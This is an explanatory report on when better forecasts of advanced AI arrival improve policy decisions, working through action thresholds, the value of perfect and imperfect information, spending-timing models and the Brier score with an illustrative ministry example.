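# When Better Forecasts Improve Policy Decisions: Expert Surveys, Trend Extrapolation and Decision-Relevant Forecasts

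## The decision, the forecast and the example used throughout

A forecast is an estimate of how probable a future event is, or when it is likely to happen. Governments consult forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence because they have to decide on budgets, laws and security arrangements years before anyone knows how capable the systems will be. Decision analysis, the study of how to choose among options with uncertain consequences, can help determine whether a better forecast would improve those decisions. The answer depends at least as much on the decision as on the forecast.

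Two officials disagree by decades about when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work. One expects it by 2032, the other not before 2060. Their minister asks whether to fund a small team that tests new AI systems for dangerous abilities. Both say yes, and both may well be right, because the team is cheap and already has plenty to test in today's systems, whichever date is correct. The minister then asks about a large emergency reserve that would pay off only if such AI arrived before 2030. Revising the probability of that from 9 to 12 percent could change the right decision from refusal to approval, if the reserve's costs and expected benefits balance somewhere between those figures.

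People can also agree on a forecast and still disagree about policy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a government official and a venture capitalist could do so because they weigh security risks against innovation differently. Language models drafted their RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and human researchers checked it.

### Options, states and expected loss

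An option is something the decision maker can do. A state of the world is a way things may turn out: AI of a stated kind arrives within five years, or it does not. Each pairing of an option with a state carries a loss, and each state has a probability, which expresses how strongly the decision maker expects it. The expected loss of an option is the average of its losses, each weighted by its probability:

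expected loss of an option = sum over all states of (probability of the state × loss of that option in that state)

If an option's loss is 10 with probability 0.9 and 60 with probability 0.1, its expected loss is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15. The usual rule is to take the option with the lowest expected loss.

The rule requires all losses to be measured on one scale because, as *The Theory of Value and the Science of Decision* puts it, preference can hold only between like quantities. Money, lives and political embarrassment are not obviously alike. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, suggest that someone who would pay a certain sum to avoid a serious administrative annoyance can enter that sum as the loss. The rule can also compare only the options that someone has already thought of and picked as worth comparing, and Raiffa and Schlaifer concede that this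 step is pure intuition.

Averaging also treats a loss of 100 as ten times as bad as a loss of 10, which is wrong for a ministry that could not survive the larger loss. Using a single probability for each state makes sense only if the choice doesn't affect that probability. A government that could speed up or delay the arrival of advanced AI would need a separate set of probabilities for each option.

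### Where the value of information comes from

Raiffa and Schlaifer asked how much a business should spend on information before it acts. They compared the best act on present knowledge with the best act once the truth is known. The value of learning the truth is the gain from switching between them, which is zero if the truth would not change the original choice. Because the truth is not known in advance, they averaged this gain over all the possibilities, weighting each by the decision maker's present probability for it.

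The value of information is how much it lowers the expected loss of the best choice, before subtracting the cost of obtaining it. The value of perfect information is how much that expected loss would fall if the decision-maker learned the truth for certain before choosing, and no forecast of the same variable can be worth more.

It is hard to say how much of this was new in 1961. Raiffa and Schlaifer offered "better than even money" that any particular formula in the book had already appeared in print. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) traces the analysis of the simplest case, a choice between acting and waiting, to their book and Schlaifer's 1959 book.

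Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, took up the question in "Information Value Theory" (1966), later reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He objected that Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures information by probabilities alone. If losing all one's money on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information in Shannon's sense. Howard argued that a theory must include consequences to describe how much an uncertainty matters to someone with a decision to make. He proposed imagining a clairvoyant who knows the truth and will sell it. The most that person would pay the clairvoyant is an upper limit on the worth of any real study of the same question.

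In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own cost or the lowest rival bid. The cost may lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2, with all values in each range equally likely. The best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96, or about 0.28. A clairvoyant who revealed the company's own cost would add only 1/96 to the expected profit, while one who revealed the lowest rival bid would double it by adding 27/96.

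Knowing the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much to the company as knowing its own cost, even though the rival's range is only twice as wide. This is because a company that knows the rival's bid can win the contract at the best possible price or stay out. Knowing its own cost helps it avoid work that would lose money, but doesn't help it win.

Bickel cites a 1974 proof by Gould that greater initial uncertainty does not necessarily make information more valuable, so commissioning research on whatever seems most uncertain is a poor rule for officials to follow.

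### What makes a forecast good

People usually judge forecasters by calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Events given a 30 percent chance, for example, should happen 30 percent of the time. But calibration by itself doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days in some town, and a forecaster says "30 percent" every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless to a farmer who knows the climate, because she only repeats the base rate, the frequency with which the event happens anyway. In lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017), such a source is "totally uninformative", meaning that its messages never change the listener's probability.

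Now suppose a colleague says 90 percent on a quarter of mornings and 10 percent on the rest, and rain follows at exactly those rates. He is just as well calibrated, but he also has discrimination, which is how far a forecaster's probabilities differ between cases where the event happens and cases where it does not. His forecasts average 70 percent before wet days and about 13 percent before dry ones. The farmer can use these forecasts if there is something she would do differently on a wet day.

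Forecasters can't check their predictions about the arrival of advanced AI every day, as they can with rain. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for checking calibration among the field's main weaknesses. An official therefore has to judge these forecasts largely by how people made them and which decisions they bear on.

An expert survey collects probabilities or dates from many specialists and summarises them with a median or an averaged curve. A trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements and extends it. Russell and Norvig did this in 1995 when they correctly projected that a chess program would overtake the best human player in 1997. A decision-relevant forecast addresses a question whose answer could move the decision maker's probability across an action threshold, which is the probability at which two options have equal expected loss.

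These labels overlap. "Survey" and "extrapolation" describe how somebody produced a forecast, while "decision-relevant" describes its bearing on a particular choice, so a survey that asks the right question can be decision-relevant too. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked a panel of experts what research on AI forecasting should tackle, and making forecasts guide action was among the highest priorities. The panel was small, with 15 experts answering the first round and 12 of them rating the results.

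### Why "when will AI arrive?" needs a definition

The arrival time of advanced AI is the date at which AI first meets a stated definition of advanced capability, and it means very little without that definition. Sarma and colleagues collect several definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and related terms. One requires systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another requires systems that match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is much stricter. "Transformative AI" instead refers to AI that changes the economy or society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

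Even with the bar fixed, the date on which AI "arrives" depends on what counts as arrival. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, and when people use it widely in products and workplaces. Measurable changes to productivity, jobs or national security come later still. This report calls these stages capability, deployment and social effect. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right, because the first is forecasting capability and the second social effect. The choice of target can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey that the review cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

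How far apart the dates will be is disputed. Productivity in American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment. Past delays are therefore weak evidence of how long the delays will be with AI.

Clearing up the definitions doesn't remove the disagreement either. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

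A policy maker needs to know which date a policy depends on. Safety and security measures have to be timed to when a capability first appears, since a dangerous system can do harm before most people have access to it. Labour and education policy can wait for signs of social effects and then adjust. In exercises that RAND researchers ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

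### The ministry's choice

A ministry must decide whether to prepare now for advanced AI or to wait. Preparing means a programme of safety and security measures, so the relevant date is when the capability first exists. Advanced AI "arrives" when at least one developer has a system that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The ministry initially puts the probability of arrival within five years at 25 percent.

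Preparing costs 20 whether or not advanced AI arrives within the five years. If it arrives, an unprepared ministry loses 100 and a prepared one loses 40. If it does not arrive, there is no further loss. These numbers, including the 25 percent, are invented for illustration, and the units are arbitrary.

| Total loss (illustrative) | Advanced AI arrives within five years (probability 25 percent) | Advanced AI does not arrive within five years (probability 75 percent) |
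|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 20 + 40 = 60 | 20 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 |

The table leaves out much that a real ministry would worry about. In the example, preparation works equally well whether the system appears next month or in the fifth year. The ministry cannot choose a cheaper, partial measure or change course in year two, and its choice does not affect when the system arrives. The ministry also learns of the arrival when it happens, although Sarma and colleagues doubt that laboratory tests can settle whether a system has such broad capabilities.

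In the table, preparing is better if advanced AI arrives, and waiting is better if it does not. If one option were better in both cases, the ministry could choose it immediately, and no forecast of the arrival time would be worth paying for, however well calibrated.

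## Finding the probability at which the choice changes

The ministry starts with a 25 percent probability that advanced AI will arrive within five years. Before paying anyone to improve that estimate, it can calculate how much the estimate would have to change to alter its choice. The ministry's starting numbers and the calculations below about its choice are illustrative.

### The action threshold

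Call the probability of arrival p. If the ministry prepares, it pays 20 in any case and loses another 40 if advanced AI arrives, so its expected loss is 20 + 40p. If it waits, its expected loss is 100p. The two are equal when

20 + 40p = 100p, which gives p = 20/60 = 1/3

The action threshold is a probability of one third, above which the ministry should prepare and below which it should wait. At 25 percent, the expected loss is 25 from waiting and 30 from preparing, so the ministry should wait.

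The same steps work for any choice between paying for protection and going without:

action threshold = cost of acting ÷ loss that acting prevents

Preparing costs 20 and cuts the loss from 100 to 40. Because it prevents a loss of 60, preparing lowers the total expected loss only when the probability is above 20/60, or about 33 percent. Mistakenly dividing by the full 100 gives a threshold of 20 percent. A ministry using that threshold would prepare at a probability of 25 percent and raise its expected loss, including the cost of preparing, by 5.

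Weather forecasters call this rule the cost-loss model. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning system for weather forecasting, credits it to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). Their version assumes that protection prevents all of the damage. So if covering a crop costs 10 and frost would otherwise cause 100 in damage, a farmer should cover it whenever the probability of frost is above 10 percent.

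*The threshold model revisited* describes a version that Pauker and Kassirer developed and doctors use. A doctor who isn't sure that a patient has a disease compares the harm of treating a healthy patient with the benefit of treating a sick one. The threshold is the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit. For the ministry, preparing needlessly wastes 20, and preparing when AI does arrive leaves it 40 better off than waiting would. The threshold is therefore 20 ÷ (20 + 40), which is again one third.

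The threshold is only as accurate as the estimates of cost and loss used to calculate it. If preparation prevented a loss of 80 instead of 60, the threshold would fall to 25 percent, equal to the ministry's present forecast, and the ministry would be indifferent between preparing and not preparing. A ministry that doubts its own safety measures might learn more from testing them than from another forecast of when AI will arrive. Evidence of unusually fast progress might also raise both the probability of arrival and the damage the ministry expects from it, and the greater expected damage would lower the threshold.

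People often argue that governments should plan for early arrival because preparing too little would cost far more than preparing too much. In the formula's terms, they claim that the loss prevented is large compared with the cost of acting, which makes the threshold low. Sarma and colleagues set out this argument and the objection that some costs of acting early are hard to see. For example, compliance rules can favour established companies over start-ups, and nobody can count the research projects that regulation discouraged. An official who leaves out such costs will set the threshold too low. Including hidden costs of 10 would raise the ministry's threshold from one third to one half.

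Sarma and colleagues also warn that the argument can justify almost any precaution if people push it far enough. Putting numbers on the argument helps show where it stops holding. For example, a measure that costs 20 and prevents a loss of 2,000 isn't worth taking if the probability of that loss is below 1 percent.

### What the truth would be worth

Suppose Howard's clairvoyant offers to tell the ministry whether advanced AI will arrive within five years. The ministry will prepare and lose 60 if the answer is yes, and wait and lose nothing if it is no. It gives "yes" a probability of 25 percent, so its expected loss with perfect information is 0.25 × 60 = 15. Without the information, its best option has an expected loss of 25, so the value of perfect information is 25 − 15 = 10.

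All of that 10 comes from hearing that AI will arrive. This has a probability of 0.25 and makes the ministry prepare, which saves 40, so it contributes 0.25 × 40 = 10. Hearing that AI will not arrive changes nothing, because the ministry was going to wait anyway.

Below the threshold, perfect information is worth 40p. Above it, the ministry would prepare anyway, so perfect information helps only when the answer is "no", which saves the 20 it would have wasted. Its value is therefore 20 × (1 − p). The two values are equal at a probability of one third, where perfect information is worth 13.3.

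| Probability of arrival within five years (illustrative) | Expected loss if it waits | Expected loss if it prepares | Expected loss with perfect information | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5 | 22 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 percent | 10 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| 25 percent | 25 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| One third | 33.3 | 33.3 | 20 | 13.3 |
| 50 percent | 50 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 75 percent | 75 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
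| 90 percent | 90 | 56 | 54 | 2 |

Knowing whether the arrival will happen is worth most to the ministry when its probability is one third, because the ministry is then most uncertain about what to do. At 50 percent, the arrival itself is most uncertain, but knowing is worth no more than at 25 percent.

When p is 5 percent, waiting is very probably right, and the clairvoyant would very probably confirm it. As p rises, waiting is more likely to be a mistake, so the clairvoyant's answer becomes more valuable. Once p passes one third, the ministry switches to preparing. It then risks preparing unnecessarily, but this becomes less likely as p rises further, so the answer becomes less valuable again.

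Weather researchers find the same peak when they compare users facing the same event. In *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023), a forecast has the greatest economic value for the user whose ratio of cost to loss equals the event's base rate. Before seeing the forecast, that user is indifferent between taking protective action and not taking it.

De Lara and Gossner (2019) prove a more general result in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*. They define a "confidence set" as the range of probabilities over which every choice that was best at the start is still best. Information has value only if it might move the decision maker's probability outside that range. For the ministry at 25 percent, the range runs from zero to one third, so a study that could only move its estimate to between 15 and 32 percent would have no value to it, however rigorous. For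 a ministry that starts at exactly one third, the range is a single point, and any change in its estimate helps it choose.

A third option can create a wide range of probabilities over which the best choice stays the same. In an example from De Lara and Gossner, one option pays 3 in the first state and nothing in the second, another pays nothing in the first and 2.5 in the second, and a safe option pays 2 in both. The safe option is best whenever the probability of the second state is between one third and four fifths. Someone who initially puts that probability at one half can ignore any information that would leave her estimate within that range.

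Even when the ministry is nearly indifferent between its options, a forecast is worth little if the stakes are small. Multiplying every loss in the ministry's table by the same factor leaves the threshold at one third but changes the most that perfect information could be worth, which would be 0.13 if the losses were a hundredth as large and 1,333 if they were a hundred times as large.

The cost of the precaution also limits how much a forecast can be worth. The ministry can always prepare without a forecast, so it should never pay more than 20 to find out whether preparing is necessary. If the small testing team in the first section cost 1 and prevented a loss of 60, its threshold would be 1.7 percent, and no forecast of arrival could be worth as much as the team costs.

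### Policies that take time to work

So far we have assumed that preparation takes effect the day the ministry chooses it. Real measures have a lead time, the delay between deciding on a policy and having it in operation. A secure data centre, for instance, needs a site, a building and specialised hardware before it can protect anything.

In a modified example, preparation takes two years and gives no protection until it is finished. If advanced AI arrives in the first two years, a ministry that chose to prepare loses 100 on top of the 20 it spent. If it arrives in years three to five, the ministry loses 60 in total, as before. We can now compare two forecasts that each give advanced AI an even chance of arriving within five years, and so have the same median date.

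| Illustrative variant with a two-year lead time | Arrival in years one and two | Arrival in years three to five | Expected loss if it prepares | Expected loss if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 10 percent | 40 percent | 46 | 50 |
| Forecast B | 40 percent | 10 percent | 64 | 50 |

The ministry should prepare under forecast A but not under forecast B, although both have the same median. The two-year programme is worth starting only if the chance of arrival in years three to five is above one third. The chance of an earlier arrival does not affect that comparison, because the programme cannot help in that case.

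It does affect whether the ministry should look for a faster programme. Under forecast B, a programme that worked immediately would have an expected loss of 40 at the original price, so the ministry could justify paying up to 10 more for it. A real programme would also continue to protect after year five, which would strengthen the case for preparing under both forecasts.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord makes a related case against planning around one date. He uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a stricter definition than the ministry's. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, but his 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. He gives a 28 percent chance of arrival in the current American presidential term, 35 percent in the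 next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later still.

On those figures, a programme that is ready when the current term ends has a 28 percent chance of being too late. If it takes one more full term, the chance is 63 percent. An official can't get either number from the date "2030" alone. The next term is the most likely one for arrival, but planning on it would still be risky, because Kokotajlo thinks arrival is more likely than not to fall outside it.

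Ord applied this to his own work. He estimates that a book takes about five years from planning to having a real effect, and for a while he thought he no longer had time to write another. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about 1 in 5, so a new book would have about a 4 in 5 chance of taking effect in time. Whether to write it depends on how much good it would do in those cases compared with a quicker project.

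### Which policies depend on the date

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much their value depends on when transformative AI arrives. Some are worth having whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, or comes from methods very different from today's. For governments, they list technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking capability trends, and forums for international coordination. They think these investments will stay useful because they build institutions and don't depend on a particular technical design. Other policies make sense only under certain assumptions about timing. Imposing strict safety requirements in the near term assumes early arrival, while waiting to see what happens to jobs assumes a later one.

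The action threshold determines which group a policy belongs in. A policy is robust to arrival time if its threshold lies below every probability that a reasonable forecaster would defend. If reasonable forecasts fall on both sides of the threshold, the policy is contingent, and a better forecast might be worth buying. A policy can therefore change groups when its cost changes. If credible forecasts run from 10 to 50 percent, the ministry's preparation is contingent at a cost of 20. At a cost of 3, its threshold would be 5 percent, and it would be robust.

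Lead times make it harder to separate the robust policies from those that depend on a forecast, because even the robust ones are robust only to arrival dates that leave time to set them up. Governments can wait for social effects to appear before changing labour policy, but they need to prepare the means of delivering it earlier. Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining, portable benefits and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work to set up. They also concede that many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready in time under the shortest credible forecasts.

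This makes it hard to accept their remark that the difference between arrival in 2027 and in 2030 has "limited operational consequence" for decision makers. That may be true of a government choosing its general direction, but a security programme that starts in 2026 and takes two years would be ready in time for arrival in 2030 and too late for arrival in 2027.

Even if much of the best policy doesn't depend on the date, Sarma and colleagues argue that better forecasting helps officials decide when to revisit the contingent policies and makes them less likely to be caught by surprise. A ministry that can move in stages may care more about that kind of warning than about a more precise date.

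### A model of spending over time

Many decisions about AI are about how much to do and how soon, and a single threshold is too crude for these. Tristan Cook made the most detailed attempt to calculate how much arrival dates matter to such a decision, in a study of how quickly a philanthropic funder should spend money on reducing AI risk.

He started from a model he had built with Guillaume Corlouer, described in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022). In the model, one funder controls all the money that a community has set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research into making AI safe and how much on influence over the people who develop it. Unspent money earns a return. Each extra dollar spent in a given year achieves less than the one before, and influence can become more expensive as other groups compete for it.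 Research and influence together determine how prepared the community is. The probability that AGI goes well rises with preparedness, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

The model doesn't define "going well", though it could mean avoiding an existential catastrophe. It multiplies the probability that AGI arrives at each date by the probability of success at that date, then adds up the results, giving somewhat less weight to later dates. Cook calls the sum utility, and the best spending schedule maximizes it.

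In a follow-up post, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) asked what a funder gains by correcting a wrong belief about when AI will arrive. He compared a short timeline, with a median of 2027, and a medium one from the forecasting website Metaculus, with a median of 2039. He found the best spending schedule for each, then calculated how well that schedule would do if the other timeline were correct and how much better the funder would do by switching.

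Cook ran this comparison in two models. The main one is the model of money described above. The alternate one models a community's capacity, such as trained staff and accumulated skills. The community can either build up this capacity or use it immediately on work that directly reduces risk, which Cook calls "crunching". The results below assume that making AGI go well is moderately difficult.

| Correction | Utility before and after, main model | Gain, main model | Utility before and after, alternate model | Gain, alternate model |
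|---|---|---|---|---|
| From certainty in medium timelines to certainty in short ones | 0.178 to 0.213 | 20 percent | 0.113 to 0.134 | 18 percent |
| From certainty in short timelines to certainty in medium ones | 0.127 to 0.172 | 35 percent | 0.148 to 0.217 | 45 percent |

The summary at the top of the post instead gives 40 percent for moving from medium to short timelines and 20 percent for moving from short to medium, apparently with the directions reversed. Cook's discussion of the results supports the figures in the table, since he says the largest gains go to people who are highly confident in short timelines.

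He suggests why that mistake does more harm. A funder who wrongly expects AGI very soon spends heavily now and loses the growth that money would have earned. A community that uses its capacity too early loses even more, which would explain the 45 percent.

These gains are for a funder who has already learned that she was wrong, so a forecast would be worth less to her beforehand. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that she is 95 percent sure of short timelines and behaves as if she were certain. In the main model, switching to the right schedule would add 0.045 to her utility if she turned out to be wrong. She thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance of that, so she should value learning the truth at only about 0.002. Cook himself notes that to use his results, people need to estimate how likely their beliefs are to change, and by how much.

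Cook found little or no gain from shifting a funder's credence in short timelines, meaning the probability the funder gives them, by less than 10 percentage points. Even a shift from 40 to 60 percent gained very little. With equal credence in the two timelines, the combined median is 2030, and raising the credence in short timelines to 75 percent only brings it forward to 2028.

De Lara and Gossner's work may help explain this. They show that when the best choice changes smoothly with belief, the value of information grows roughly with the square of how far the belief moves, at least for small movements. A funder whose credence shifts a little changes her budget a little, and her old budget was already nearly right. If her credence moves half as far, the gain is about a quarter as large. The ministry has no in-between options. If it starts at the threshold and its probability rises by 10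 points, switching to preparation saves 6, while a 5-point rise saves 3.

The exact percentages are not reliable. The inputs are Cook's own guesses, as he says, and the dates are from 2022, when a median of 2027 was five years away. Cook and Corlouer also acknowledge that their model accounts poorly for research by people outside the community and holds diminishing returns constant over time. Cook expected a more cautious version of the model to show smaller gains in the same direction.

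The recommended spending rate also depends on the choice of model. With a median AGI arrival date of 2030, Cook and Corlouer recommend spending between about 25 and 35 percent of the money each year, depending on how hard it is to make AI safe. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents another model, in which the best rate never exceeds 5 percent a year even on an aggressive timeline, but describes that model as wrong, though perhaps still right in the ways that matter. In Cook and Corlouer's model with moderate difficulty, moving the median from 2030 to 2050 cuts the recommended rate from about 30 percent to 10. Switching to the other model cuts it more, with little change in the forecast. A funder deciding how fast to spend would therefore probably gain more from learning what her money achieves than from learning when AGI will arrive.

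## Working out what an imperfect forecast is worth

Howard's clairvoyant would be worth 10 to the ministry because she is never wrong. Before it hires a real forecaster, the ministry can calculate how much the chance of error lowers that value. The ministry and the forecasters below are fictional, and the calculations are illustrative.

### From a report to a decision

Suppose a team offers to study whether advanced AI will arrive within five years and to report either "early" or "late". If advanced AI will arrive in that time, the team has a 70 percent chance of reporting "early", which is its hit rate. If it won't, the team has a 20 percent chance of reporting "early", which is its false alarm rate.

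The ministry begins by listing the possible reports, of which there are two. It then works out how probable arrival would be after each one, using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

probability of arrival after a report = (starting probability × chance of that report if AI arrives) ÷ (overall chance of that report)

The rule is easier to follow with counts. Out of 1,000 cases like this one, AI arrives in 250, and the team reports "early" in 175 of those. It also reports "early" in 150 of the 750 cases where AI doesn't arrive. AI therefore arrives in 175 of the 325 cases with an "early" report, or 54 percent, and in 75 of the 675 cases with a "late" report, or 11 percent.

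| Report (illustrative) | Chance of this report | Probability of arrival after it | Expected loss if the ministry prepares | Expected loss if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Early" | 32.5 percent | 54 percent | 41.5 | 53.8 |
| "Late" | 67.5 percent | 11 percent | 24.4 | 11.1 |

The ministry should prepare if the team reports "early" and wait if it reports "late". The expected loss is then 0.325 × 41.5 + 0.675 × 11.1 = 21. Choosing now, without the team's report, has an expected loss of 25, so the report is worth 4. The ministry should pay no more than that for it, and less if the study would delay the decision.

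All of the 4 comes from the "early" reports, since the ministry would have waited anyway. In the 1,000 cases, preparing after "early" saves 40 in 175 of them and wastes 20 in 150, a net saving of 4,000. For any team the ministry might follow in this way, the saving per case is

10 × hit rate − 15 × false alarm rate

If the result is negative, the ministry should ignore the team, so the report is worth zero. A ten-point rise in the false alarm rate lowers the report's value by 1.5, while the same rise in the hit rate adds only 1, because the ministry thinks non-arrival is three times as likely as arrival, which leaves more chances for a false alarm.

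The ministry has to judge these two rates because there are no past forecasts of AI's arrival to measure them from, so its answer is only as good as its judgement. If the team's real false alarm rate were 30 percent, its report would be worth 2.5, and at 47 percent it would be worth nothing.

### Why a little information can be worth nothing

Suppose a cheaper team reports "early" in 50 percent of cases where AI arrives and 40 percent of cases where it doesn't. The probability of arrival is 29 percent after "early" and 22 percent after "late". The report is somewhat informative, but both probabilities are below the ministry's action threshold of one third, so the ministry waits either way and the report is worth nothing. If the ministry prepared whenever the team reported "early", its expected loss would rise by 1.

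Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the general condition for someone who would otherwise take no action. The ratio of the hit rate to the false alarm rate has to exceed

[r ÷ (1 − r)] × [(1 − s) ÷ s]

where r is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting prevents, and s is the starting probability. For the ministry this is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The first team's ratio is 3.5 and the cheaper team's is 1.25.

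The required ratio rises as the event becomes less likely. If the ministry had started at 10 percent, it would need a ratio of 4.5, which is higher than even the first team's. That team's report is useful only if the ministry starts between 12.5 and 57 percent. Outside that range, the ministry is too sure of its choice for either report to change it.

Suppose a team is right equally often whether or not AI arrives. At 50 percent accuracy, it does no better than a coin toss. Raising its accuracy to 60 percent gains the ministry nothing, but each further ten percentage points adds 2.5, so a perfect team is worth 10. This pattern is the reverse of the diminishing returns that economists expect from most goods.

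In *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984), Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that something similar happens in many decisions besides yes-or-no choices. As Chade and Schlee restate it in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (2001), the theorem applies when there are finitely many states and possible messages, the information improves smoothly from nothing, and the best choice changes smoothly with it. Under these conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. Unless the information is useless throughout, its value must therefore grow at an increasing rate over some range.

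When policymakers are setting a budget rather than making a yes-or-no choice, even information that barely changes their beliefs can have some value. That value is very small, though, because it grows with the square of the change in belief when the change is small, as De Lara and Gossner found.

Chade and Schlee conclude that people won't buy information in small quantities and that their demand for it will jump as the price falls. For a ministry with a fixed research budget, this favours one thorough study over several superficial ones.

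Several weak studies can be useful together if their errors are unrelated. Two teams like the cheaper one would both report "early" in 25 percent of cases where AI arrives and 16 percent where it doesn't. When both report "early", the probability of arrival is 34 percent, just over the threshold, so the pair is worth 0.1 although neither team is worth anything alone. Three such teams are worth 0.29 and four are worth 0.44. Teams that read the same papers and make the same assumptions tend to make the same mistakes, so adding a second such team might add nothing.

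The theorem has exceptions, such as the ministry that starts exactly at its threshold. Chade and Schlee give another example, in which one message, however rare, removes all uncertainty. A source that detected only 2 percent of arrivals but never raised a false alarm would be worth 0.2 to the ministry.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, objects that the result depends on how one measures the amount of information. With one natural measure, returns diminish from the start, so the result does not show that information always has to reach a minimum quantity before it is worth buying. But the cheaper team's report is worth zero on any measure, because no choice depends on it.

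### What the Brier score measures

Most evaluations of forecasters leave out the decisions that forecasts inform. They usually use the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Someone who says 30 percent scores 0.09 if the event doesn't occur and 0.49 if it does. If an event happens in 25 percent of cases, a forecaster who says 25 percent every time has an average score of 0.1875.

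In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts, which Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, uses to compare several measures of forecast quality:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency with which events given that probability occurred. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Resolution is the variance of those frequencies around the base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts the same events.

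Resolution is closely related to discrimination. Baranovski shows that, for a calibrated forecaster, resolution divided by uncertainty equals the gap between her average probability when the event happens and her average when it doesn't. If the ministry's first team reported 54 and 11 percent instead of "early" and "late", it would average 41 percent before arrivals and 20 percent otherwise, with a resolution of 0.040 and a Brier score of 0.147.

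High resolution can make up for imperfect calibration. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains half the time. The first always says 50 percent and is perfectly calibrated. The second correctly says 100 percent before 99 percent of wet days and 0 percent before 99 percent of dry days. On the remaining days, she says 49 percent when the true frequency is 51, or 51 when it is 49. She is slightly miscalibrated, but no decision-maker would do better by listening to the first forecaster instead.

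### A less accurate forecaster who is more useful

The Brier score identifies informed forecasters better than calibration alone. But a forecaster with a better Brier score can still be less useful for a particular decision than one with a worse score, even when both are perfectly calibrated.

Ana and Ben both forecast whether advanced AI will arrive within five years. Ana says 0 percent in the sixth of cases where she finds evidence that rules it out, and 30 percent otherwise. Ben says 43 percent in the tenth of cases where he finds signs of unusually fast progress, and 23 percent otherwise. Both sets of forecasts average 25 percent, the ministry's starting probability.

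| Forecaster (illustrative) | Stated probabilities | Resolution | Brier score | Value to the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 percent in a sixth of cases, 30 percent otherwise | 0.0125 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Ben | 43 percent in a tenth of cases, 23 percent otherwise | 0.0036 | 0.184 | 0.58 |

Ana has the better score, but the ministry should hire Ben. Her forecasts never exceed one third, the probability above which preparing is worthwhile, so the ministry would wait whatever she told it. When Ben forecasts 43 percent, preparing costs 20 and prevents an expected loss of 0.43 × 60 = 25.8, which saves 5.8. He gives that forecast a tenth of the time, so his advice is worth 0.58 on average.

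Ana's score comes from recognising cases in which AI will certainly not arrive. This doesn't change the ministry's decision, because it was already choosing not to prepare. A ministry whose preparations cost 6 instead of 20 would have a threshold of 10 percent and would prepare unless a forecast fell below that. Ana could save it 6 in a sixth of cases, an average saving of 1 per case, while Ben's forecasts would never be low enough to stop it preparing.

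The Brier score can't reflect any of this because it weights all thresholds equally. Baranovski shows that, for a calibrated forecaster, the score depends on how well the forecasts separate events from non-events, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 100 percent. A threshold of 90 percent counts as much as one of 5 percent, even for someone who uses only one of them. The score therefore suits a forecaster with many unknown clients whose thresholds could be anywhere, but the ministry knows its own threshold.

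Even forecasters with equal scores may not be equally useful. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives an example of two calibrated forecasters with identical resolution. The first forecasts 50 percent in two thirds of cases and splits the rest evenly between 0 and 100 percent. The second forecasts about 21 percent in half of cases and 79 percent in the other half. The first is more useful to someone who acts when the probability is above 25 percent, and the second is more useful to someone whose threshold is 50 percent.

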